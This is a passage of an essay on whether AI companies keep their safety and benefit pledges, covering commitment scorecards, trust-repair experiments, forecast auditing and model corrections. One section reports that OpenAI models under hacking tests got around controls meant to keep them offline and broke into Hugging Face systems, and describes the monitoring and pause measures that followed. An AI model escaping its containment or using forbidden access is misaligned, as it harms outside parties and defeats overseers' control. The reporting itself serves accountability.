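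Most of the list, however, doesn't show whether Anthropic would stop training a model it couldn't make safe. Delaying Mythos comes closest, but Anthropic had already built that model. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told Ortutay that "the real test" would come when the public benefit becomes costly. Pausing would cost a listed company far more than anything Amodei named.

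### Scoring companies against their pledges

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) divided the eight commitments of 2023 into specific criteria and scored 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was 53%. On the promise to protect model weights from theft, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

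A company that scored zero here may have had excellent security for its weights and said nothing about it, perhaps to avoid helping thieves. Likewise, a high score may reflect good disclosure rather than good conduct. OpenAI's pledge of 20% of its compute wasn't one of the eight commitments, so the company's failure to keep it couldn't lower its score.

The commitments also covered fewer models than they seemed to. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 made commitments about models that were "more powerful than the current industry frontier". A company could release a model slightly weaker than its competitor's best one and say the commitments didn't apply. When eight more companies signed that September, the White House changed the comparison to each company's own most advanced model, which closed that gap.

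In Seoul, companies agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. By December 2025, the evaluation group METR had counted 12 published frameworks, while 20 companies had signed the agreement. Such a count is easy to verify, but it doesn't distinguish careful frameworks from vague ones. SaferAI, a French nonprofit, scored the 12 frameworks against 65 criteria drawn partly from risk management in other industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. They measure only what the companies wrote, so a company could score well and still ignore its framework.

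The AI Safety Index assesses companies' conduct as well as their documents. A panel of independent experts grades companies from A to F in six areas, including risk assessment, governance and planning for catastrophe, using public evidence and the companies' answers to a survey. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI each got a C+, Google DeepMind got a C, and the five other companies got grades in the D range. The Summer 2026 edition called on companies to "reverse the backsliding on pause commitments" and to make the thresholds in their frameworks measurable.

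The grades depend heavily on the experts' judgment, and the institute isn't neutral. It campaigns for strict limits on advanced AI, and its chair, Max Tegmark, signed the November statement. The French company Mistral told Axios that the approach penalizes open models, whose customers can add their own safety controls (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026). That is a fair objection to some of the criteria, but it doesn't excuse a company from keeping its commitments.

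Because no scorer can see inside the companies, the individual findings are more useful to a town council or an insurer than the overall grades. Anyone can check whether a company published a report it had promised, but the difference between a C and a C+ depends on the panel's judgment.

### Whether broken benefit promises weaken safety promises

If a company promises a cure and doesn't deliver, people might also stop believing what it says about safety. The closest research is on *corporate hypocrisy*, the belief that a company claims to be something it isn't. In three experiments that Tillmann Wagner, Richard Lutz and Barton Weitz published in 2009, participants read a company's statement about its social responsibility and a report that it had behaved otherwise.

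In the first experiment, the researchers varied whether the company's statement came before or after the report of its bad behavior. Participants thought the company more hypocritical when the statement came first. Those who thought it hypocritical also believed it was less responsible and liked it less. Making a statement could therefore leave a company worse off than saying nothing.

The second experiment suggested that an abstract statement did less damage than a concrete one if the company made it before the bad behavior came out. This gives companies a reason to be vague, which is bad for anyone who wants promises that can be checked. In the third experiment, warning people that they might hear criticism reduced the impression of hypocrisy, but a guilty company could use that tactic too.

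These findings might explain why Anthropic attracts criticism that quieter companies escape, since its statements about safety came before the behavior that conflicted with them. Research by Jillian Jordan and colleagues suggests a possible defense. They found in 2017 that people dislike hypocrites largely because their moral talk falsely implies that they behave well. Participants were much more forgiving of people who condemned a behavior but admitted that they sometimes did it. A company could similarly say, "We think this race is dangerous, and we are in it." Anthropic has said something close to this for years, and critics still call it hypocritical, so admitting the conflict may not be enough when a company also advertises its virtue.

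The experiments by Wagner and colleagues don't settle whether breaking a promise about benefits makes people doubt a company's safety promises. In those experiments, the company's statement and behavior both concerned social responsibility, whereas curing a disease and controlling a model are different tasks. Failing to deliver a promised cure should therefore cast doubt on a safety promise mainly when people blame dishonesty rather than incompetence. Dropping a safety commitment is more damaging in this respect, because a company can always choose to keep it, so people can't blame bad luck.

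Nobody appears to have tested whether an AI company's broken promises about benefits make people doubt its safety promises. A researcher could tell all participants that a fictional AI company had pledged to have outsiders test its models. Some participants would also read that the company had promised a cancer drug within five years and delivered it. Others would read that the drug had failed despite honest work, or that the company had known it would fail. A control group would read nothing about a drug. If belief in the testing pledge fell only when the company had known the drug would fail, broken benefit promises would damage trust in safety promises by revealing dishonesty. If belief fell just as much after an honest failure, even a sincere company would have to be very careful about promising cures.

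### The parts of a believable commitment

The broken and revised pledges suggest what a company should include in the next one:

- **A measurable act.** "Safety efforts" can cover almost anything, but an outsider can count chip-hours or check whether a report exists.
- **A date.** Google could publish late without clearly breaking its word because nobody had set a deadline.
- **An outside checker** who can see the records and publish what they show, and whom the company can't dismiss for an unwelcome finding.
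- **A stated exit condition.** If a company will keep a promise only while its rivals do the same, it should say so in the promise and name the rivals.
- **Advance notice of any change,** long enough for employees, customers and legislators to respond.
- **A cost for breach** that is higher than what the company would gain by breaking its word.

A board of trustees isn't necessarily an outside checker in this sense. Anthropic's trust elects three of the company's seven directors. Other shareholders elect another three, and the founders hold a majority of those votes. The trust also nominates the seventh, but it needs the consent of a board committee that the founders will probably control. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told Ortutay that trustees who disagreed with the directors might not be able to remove a majority of them.

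OpenAI's pledge of 2023 could have read as follows. The number of chip-hours is invented:

> From 1 August 2023 to 31 July 2027, our Superalignment team will have at least 20 million chip-hours a year, on chips as good as those we use to train our own models. Work by other teams does not count. An outside auditor will check our usage records every six months and publish the result. We may end this commitment early if the three independent scientists named below decide that the team cannot make good use of the chips. If we end or change it for any other reason, we will give 90 days' notice and treat the missing hours as a shortfall. For every hour we fall short, we will pay twice the market price to alignment researchers outside the company.

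This version makes clear whether the pledge meant 20% a year or 5%, prevents OpenAI from giving the team its oldest hardware, and specifies what happens if OpenAI disbands the team. If OpenAI had supplied only 5 million chip-hours in a year, and so fallen 15 million short, at a market price of $2 an hour it would have owed outside researchers $60 million (15 million × $2 × 2). The price is doubled because at the market price alone, OpenAI could have kept the chips for its own use without losing anything. OpenAI could also break a promise to pay, so it would have had to deposit the money in advance or sign a contract with the researchers who would receive it.

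The law can supply some of these parts. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, and the state can seek up to $1 million for each violation. A developer that makes a material change has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons, so the public may hear about the change only afterward. Because companies write their own frameworks, a stricter promise creates more ways to break the law. Calvin also criticized Anthropic for creating a separate and, in his view, weaker "frontier compliance framework" alongside its main policy. Amodei defended this too on grounds of flexibility. A company that does this should say plainly which of its promises the state can enforce.

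### Keeping room to revise

Companies have good reasons not to make every promise permanent. In 2023 Anthropic was writing rules for models that didn't exist yet, to limit dangers nobody knew how to measure. Some of those rules were bound to turn out useless or too weak. A company that had to keep running an outdated test would waste researchers' time and might look safer than it was.

Anthropic's argument that others will build powerful AI regardless also deserves more respect than its critics give it, because a company that stops alone may barely delay dangerous models. And if companies can never change their promises, their lawyers will advise them to promise very little.

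These are reasons to allow revision, but not to let a company revise every commitment in the same way. It could change the details of a test with a short public note but require a much slower process for its most important commitments, such as six months' notice and the consent of people it doesn't employ. It could also make a promise to pause conditional from the beginning: "We will stop training models above this threshold if these four companies do the same." Such a promise is easier to keep than a unilateral one, so people have more reason to believe it.

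The board member's image of the mast supports the critics more than Anthropic. In the *Odyssey*, Odysseus has his crew tie him to the mast because he knows he will want to steer toward the Sirens once he hears them. He orders the crew to tie him tighter if he begs for release. A commitment to pause is useful for the same reason, since the company will most want to get out of it when a rival is ahead and a powerful model is nearly finished.

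The timing of a revision affects whether people believe the company's reasons for it. A company that loosens a safety rule eight days before a launch will have trouble convincing anyone that the launch had nothing to do with it. Its reasons would be much easier to believe if it had proposed the same change a year earlier, with no model awaiting release.

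## Judging a company's record and answering for a failed promise

Critics of AI companies tend to quote the predictions that failed, while the companies quote the ones that came true. Both lists can be accurate and still mislead readers about how reliable a company is. An auditor can avoid this by deciding which statements to count, and how to grade them, before checking the outcomes.

### How to audit a record

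An audit takes five steps:

1. Choose a period and a set of sources, such as every blog post, interview and earnings call from one year. Copy out each statement about the future with its date and exact words.
2. Sort the statements into forecasts and promises.
3. For each one, write down what would count as success, by what date, and whose figures would settle it. Do this before looking at the outcome.
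4. Grade each statement as kept, late, failed, too vague or not yet due. A forecast counts as kept if it came true.
5. Leave the modest statements in, however dull they are.

The exact words of a prediction matter because news reports change them. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025), the transcript of a March 2025 event, Amodei said he thought AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code" in three to six months, and that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where it wrote essentially all of it. Fortune (2025) reported the first part as 90% of "all the code produced" and, in a photo caption, dropped the "may" from the second. An auditor who relied on the article would judge a bolder claim than the one Amodei made.

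The third step is the easiest to get wrong, because an auditor who knows that a few teams at Anthropic did reach 90% may be tempted to conclude that Amodei must have meant teams. If the outcome is already well known, the auditor can show only the original wording to someone who hasn't followed the story and ask that person to write the test.

Suppose a company makes 40 dated promises in a year and keeps 30 of them. A critic could truthfully list five famous failures and the company could truthfully list 20 successes, but only the full list shows that the company kept 75%. The auditor should publish the list as well as the percentage, because keeping a modest promise, such as releasing an app on time, doesn't make up for failing to deliver a promised cure.

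Here is the procedure applied to six statements, graded as of December 2026:

| Statement | Test | Grade | How another reading changes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, Tesla, April 2019: over a million robotaxis on the road "next year for sure" | A million Teslas able to carry passengers without a driver by the end of 2020 | Failed | Late by about four and a half years, if any paid service counts |
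| Amodei, Anthropic, March 2025: AI writing 90% of the code in three to six months | Share of new code worldwide by 10 September 2025 | Failed | Late, if he meant Anthropic's own code |
| Amodei, March 2025: models may reach Anthropic's third safety level that year | Anthropic applies that level's safeguards to a model by the end of 2025 | Kept | Unproven, if Anthropic had to confirm the danger |
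| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind, April 2025: the end of disease, "maybe within the next decade or so" | None that follows from the words | Too vague | Not yet due, if it means an effective treatment for every disease by 2035 |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI, October 2025: an intern-level AI research assistant by September 2026 | A system that can do research tasks lasting a few days, with guidance | Kept, according to OpenAI | Unproven, if it has to work without help |
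| Altman, October 2025: a "legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028 | OpenAI has yet to set one | Not yet due | Depends on what "legitimate" means |

Few people remember the third statement, which Amodei made in the same interview as his forecast about code. Anthropic's third safety level covers models that could help an unskilled person make chemical, biological or radiological weapons. In May 2025 the company applied that level's safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model needed them.

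### One company's code or all code

Amodei didn't say whose code he meant. About seven months after the forecast, *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, charitably assumed he meant Anthropic's. It estimated that AI was writing about half of the code that Anthropic *merged*, or added to the shared code that its staff build on. A minority of teams had reached about 90%. If scripts that someone runs once and throws away also counted, the company-wide figure was probably closer to 90% than to 50%.

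The forecast therefore failed for the world's code, came close or succeeded for all useful code at Anthropic, and succeeded for some of its teams. It came true late for Anthropic's merged code. Axios reported in January 2026, about four months after the deadline, that AI was doing 90% of the programming for Anthropic's products. It is fairest to judge the forecast by the world's code, because Amodei was answering a question about AI's effect on employment, and few listeners would have thought he was describing one company.

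Amodei judged his prediction more generously. In an interview with Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, he said it was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and some companies it works with. When Benioff asked whether that meant 90% of all Anthropic's code, Amodei replied that it was true on many teams but "not uniformly". Amodei's failure to admit the miss worried Redwood Research's author more than the forecast itself did.

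Amodei later told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the underlying technology had advanced about as he expected, "plus or minus a year or two here and there". He was describing a trend over several years, and that margin may be reasonable for such a trend. But if an auditor applied the same margin to the forecast about code, nobody could call that forecast wrong until September 2027.

### The research intern and the end of disease

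According to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*, Altman originally said "we think it is plausible" that OpenAI would have the intern by September 2026. That was a cautious forecast. Harvey (2025), in *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI’s Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028*, presented the second half of that forecast as a plan. OpenAI now calls the intern a goal it announced, which is closer to a promise because the company decides what to work on.

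OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced on 6 September that the company had, by its own measurements, met its goal of building an automated research intern. It defined a research intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) objected that OpenAI had set the goal, written the definition, taken the measurements and published the result itself.

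Much of OpenAI's evidence concerns how heavily its researchers use AI. By mid-August the median researcher was using more than $600 of it a day. This shows that researchers find it worth using, but not that it can do an intern's job. The success rates are more relevant. They generally rose between January and July, according to an AI system that classified the outcomes. But among successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours, over half needed at least one human intervention. That doesn't disqualify the system, since human interns need help too. An outsider would still want researchers who don't work for OpenAI to judge how often it succeeds at tasks lasting several days. The company could avoid this argument next time by defining "automated AI researcher" now, 15 months before the date it has given.

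Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, made his remark on *60 Minutes* when the interviewer asked him about the end of disease. Because he said "maybe," no outcome could prove him wrong, and he didn't explain what would count as the end. He has also made smaller forecasts that are easier to grade. In January 2025 he hoped that Isomorphic Labs, a drug company he also leads, would have AI-designed drugs in clinical trials by the end of that year. A year later, the target was the end of 2026. Public registries list clinical trials, so anyone can check a forecast like this, which makes it a better test of his judgment than the remark about disease.

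Musk's date also shows how customers can take a forecast as a promise. Tesla was already selling a package called Full Self-Driving, so people who had paid for it had good reason to think he was telling them when they would get it. Tesla didn't offer paid robotaxi rides until June 2025, when it started in Austin with a small number of cars and an employee in each passenger seat.

### Scoring a forecast

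The grades treat a cautious forecast that fails the same as a confident one. The *Brier score*, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, distinguishes between them. To calculate it, write the stated probability as a number between 0 and 1, write the outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, and square the gap between them. Lower scores are better:

| Stated probability | Score if it happens | Score if it doesn't |
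|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Someone who thinks an event is 60% likely gets the best expected score by saying 60%. That forecast has an expected score of 0.24 (0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36), where lower is better, while exaggerating to 90% gives 0.33 (0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.81). Over many forecasts, an executive who exaggerates will end up with a worse average than one who doesn't.

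The only probability Amodei gave in the March 2025 interview was "maybe 70 or 80 percent" that models would be as intelligent as Nobel Prize winners across many fields in two, three or perhaps four years. At 75%, the middle of that range, he will score 0.06 if it happens by March 2029 and 0.56 if it doesn't, though someone will first have to decide what the comparison with Nobel winners means. He gave no probability for the forecast about code, but the Redwood Research author thought "three to six months" implied about a 65% chance of success within six months, which would give the miss a score of 0.42.

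Most statements by executives can't be scored, because words such as "may", "plausible" and "I don't see why not" don't give a specific probability. In 1951, the CIA analyst Sherman Kent asked colleagues what they had meant by a "serious possibility" in a report they had written together, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. If the predicted event didn't happen, a forecast of 20% would score 0.04 and a forecast of 80% would score 0.64.

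An auditor can also learn little from one forecast, since someone who is right to be 90% confident will still be wrong one time in ten. Forecasters can improve their average score by choosing easy questions, so an auditor should compare people who answered the same ones. The forecasts also need to cover different subjects, because one surprise about AI progress could make several of them wrong at once. A company could meet these conditions by publishing, say, 20 forecasts every January with a probability for each. Redwood's author worried that criticism like his would discourage executives from making forecasts, and said he would go out of his way to praise those who made specific ones.

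### Experiments on apologies, denials and promises

A company that has failed has to decide what to say about it. Kim, Ferrin and colleagues (2004), in *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion*, tested whether apologizing works better than denying. They asked 200 students to imagine they were hiring a tax accountant and showed them a filmed interview in which the recruiter said the applicant's old firm had accused her of understating a client's income on a tax return. Some participants heard that she hadn't known the rules well enough, a failure of competence, while others heard that she had done it on purpose, a failure of integrity. She then either apologized and said it wouldn't happen again, or denied it and blamed office politics.

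Apologizing generally worked better when the accusation was incompetence, and denying worked better when it was dishonesty. The pattern was strongest in participants' judgments of her integrity (a standardized effect of 0.44, where 0 means the best response didn't depend on the accusation). It was weaker in their willingness to hire her (0.20) and to give her responsibility (0.14), and it didn't appear in their judgments of her competence.

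The researchers argue that people treat one mistake as weak evidence of incompetence, because skilled people sometimes do badly, but treat one dishonest act as strong evidence of dishonesty, because they think honest people don't cheat. So an apology for cheating confirms to people that the cheater is dishonest, and promising to reform doesn't help much.

In a second experiment, another 444 students also read an official ruling that the applicant was guilty or innocent. The pattern persisted, although a guilty ruling did more damage after a denial than after an apology. But when the accusation was dishonesty, a guilty applicant who had lied about it was rated hardly any worse on most measures than one who had apologized. Kim and colleagues thought it was irrational to reward lying this way and wanted managers to create stronger incentives for honesty. Neither an apology nor a denial restored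 trust to the level reported by a separate group, who rated the applicant before hearing the accusation.

These results don't justify lying, and a company that issues a false denial has many employees who may later contradict it.

Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow (2006), in *Promises and lies*, studied how trust recovers over time. They had 262 participants play seven rounds of a game with a partner whose moves they had scripted. In each round, a participant received $6 and could keep it or pass it to the partner. Passing tripled the money to $18, and the partner decided how much to return. The partner returned nothing in the first two rounds and $9 in each of the other five. Half of the participants also received messages before the first two rounds that falsely promised them $12. Before the third round, the partner sent a promise to return $9 every time, an apology, both or neither.

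The table shows how much each of these changed the chance that participants would pass the money, in percentage points:

| | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Long run (estimated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A promise, with no earlier lies | +58 | +35 | +15 | 0 |
| An apology, with no earlier lies | +6 | +7 | +4 | +2 |
| Earlier lies, with no promise or apology | 0 | −15 | −30 | −37 |

The promise restored trust sooner, but fair play without a promise eventually restored it just as fully. After the lies, the promise's effect in the third round was 51 points smaller, which left it close to zero. None of the apology's effects was large enough to rule out chance.

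The partner's apology expressed regret, but it didn't explain anything, offer any money back or promise to do better. The applicant's apology in the other experiment did include a promise, and Schweitzer and colleagues suggest that this may be one reason it worked. Real customers may recover their trust more slowly than these participants. In the game, participants found out what their partner had decided even if they kept their money, but a customer who leaves a company may never learn that it has improved.

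Later research on companies has produced mixed advice. Specialists in crisis communication have generally recommended apologizing, but Fuoli and colleagues disagree in *Denial outperforms apology in repairing organizational trust despite strong evidence of guilt*. *An Empirical Examination of Organisational Trust Recovery* compares six approaches and ranks apology and denial together as the most effective. In research on customers whom a company failed twice, first with bad service and then with a bad response to the complaint, apologies worked better after dishonesty and promises worked better after incompetence, contrary to Kim's result. Rhodes, Clarke and Yamaguchi cite evidence that apologies seem more sincere when they mention changes in procedure. A company can make such changes and show them to outsiders whichever of these results is right.

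### Amodei's "totally on us"

In the paragraph that Willison reproduced, Amodei conceded that AI companies haven't delivered on their big promises and added, with unusual directness, "That is totally on us". He described a failure of competence, or at least of speed, and Kim's experiments suggest that taking responsibility is the right response to that kind of failure. His admission is less likely to persuade people who think the companies never had good grounds for their promises, because they will hear it as a confession of dishonesty.

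Amodei's admission is an incomplete repair because it doesn't name a specific promise, a date or anyone who relied on a promise. It also shares the blame with competitors by covering "AI companies including Anthropic". In the same sentence, Amodei told critics to complain about delivery "instead of all this stuff about messaging and marketing", so he was also using the admission to win an argument. Ma reported that he vowed to make no empty promises in the meantime. That vow is probably more useful than the admission, since people can watch whether he keeps it.

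It is also easier to admit that an industry has disappointed the world than to admit that one of your own forecasts was wrong. Amodei had the chance to admit his own error when Benioff asked him about the code. A plain "no, we were late" would have been better evidence of his honesty than a general admission about the industry.

### OpenAI's disclosures and its pause

In July 2026, during tests of their hacking ability, several of OpenAI's models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI linked it to its own models on 20 July and told the public the next day.

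OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) does much of what Amodei's post didn't. The company wrote that the incident "should never have occurred". It also revealed that one of its teams had noticed an agent getting forbidden internet access in late May, about six weeks before the break-in, and said that some early signals should have prompted a faster response. The security company CrowdStrike helped check its findings, and two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published their own investigation. OpenAI also kept a small promise when it published a technical report eight days after saying, on 18 August, that one would follow "in the coming weeks".

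The changes in procedure are specific enough that someone with access could check them. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a monitoring system that adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the models it monitors. If a serious alert goes off and staff can't show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the work. OpenAI could make this easier to believe by publishing how many serious alerts it receives and how often staff pause work in response.

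The pause in training was limited, and eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* called it "narrower than the word implies". For two weeks, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for what it does, on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold for longer.

OpenAI later published figures that support this criticism. On 7 August it put extra restrictions on Astra, a new model that might be very dangerous in cyberattacks. Over the following week, in the training work OpenAI analyzed, the number of chips assigned to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, but increases for other models offset about 85% of that drop. These restrictions were separate from the two-week pause, but they show that a company can halt work on its most dangerous model and still do nearly as much training. OpenAI had no obvious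 selfish reason to publish this, which makes the rest of its account more credible.

The company may still have had mixed motives. Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI and Anthropic, which also paused some training after its own incident, were both reportedly preparing to sell shares at valuations in the trillions. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI said its new measures were part of a broader tightening of standards, not simply a reaction to the break-in. That may well be true, but it makes the measures the company owes to the people it harmed harder to distinguish from those it might drop when its priorities change.

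Going by the experiments, OpenAI responded well. Its models' attack on Hugging Face can be explained without supposing that the company wanted it, so OpenAI could accept responsibility for a failure of competence and back this up with promises and changes. People who think OpenAI deceived them earlier, when it pledged computing power to its superalignment team, will probably discount the new promises. In the long run, they will judge the company by whether its agents stay out of other companies' systems. That record had not started well by 5 September, when OpenAI acknowledged another incident.

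### Writing a correction

A company should begin a correction with the original words and their date, so that readers can see what it is correcting. It should then say whether the statement failed in the sense most listeners would have understood, what went wrong, and when it first knew. If people lost money or made plans relying on the statement, the company should say what it will do for them. Any new promise needs a date and somebody outside the company to check it.

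Amodei could have corrected his forecast about code like this in October 2025. The figure of one half is Redwood's estimate, and the explanation is invented:

> In March I said that AI would be writing 90% of the code within six months. I was wrong. Most people thought I meant code everywhere, and the real figure for that is far lower. At Anthropic, AI writes about half of the code we merge, although a few teams have reached 90%. I had been listening mostly to those teams. I was also wrong when I recently called the prediction "absolutely true". From January we will publish the company-wide figure every three months, and an outside auditor will check how we count it.

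This would have embarrassed him for a day or two, but programmers and students would have learned something useful, because AI writing half the code at a leading AI company is still a remarkable change.

The company should send the correction to the people who heard the original statement, including Fortune's readers in this case, as soon as it expects to miss its target. Anthropic may soon need to write another correction. It predicted that powerful AI would exist by early 2027, and Redwood's author feared that the company would be slow to admit a mistake. If Anthropic already doubts that date, it can say so now.
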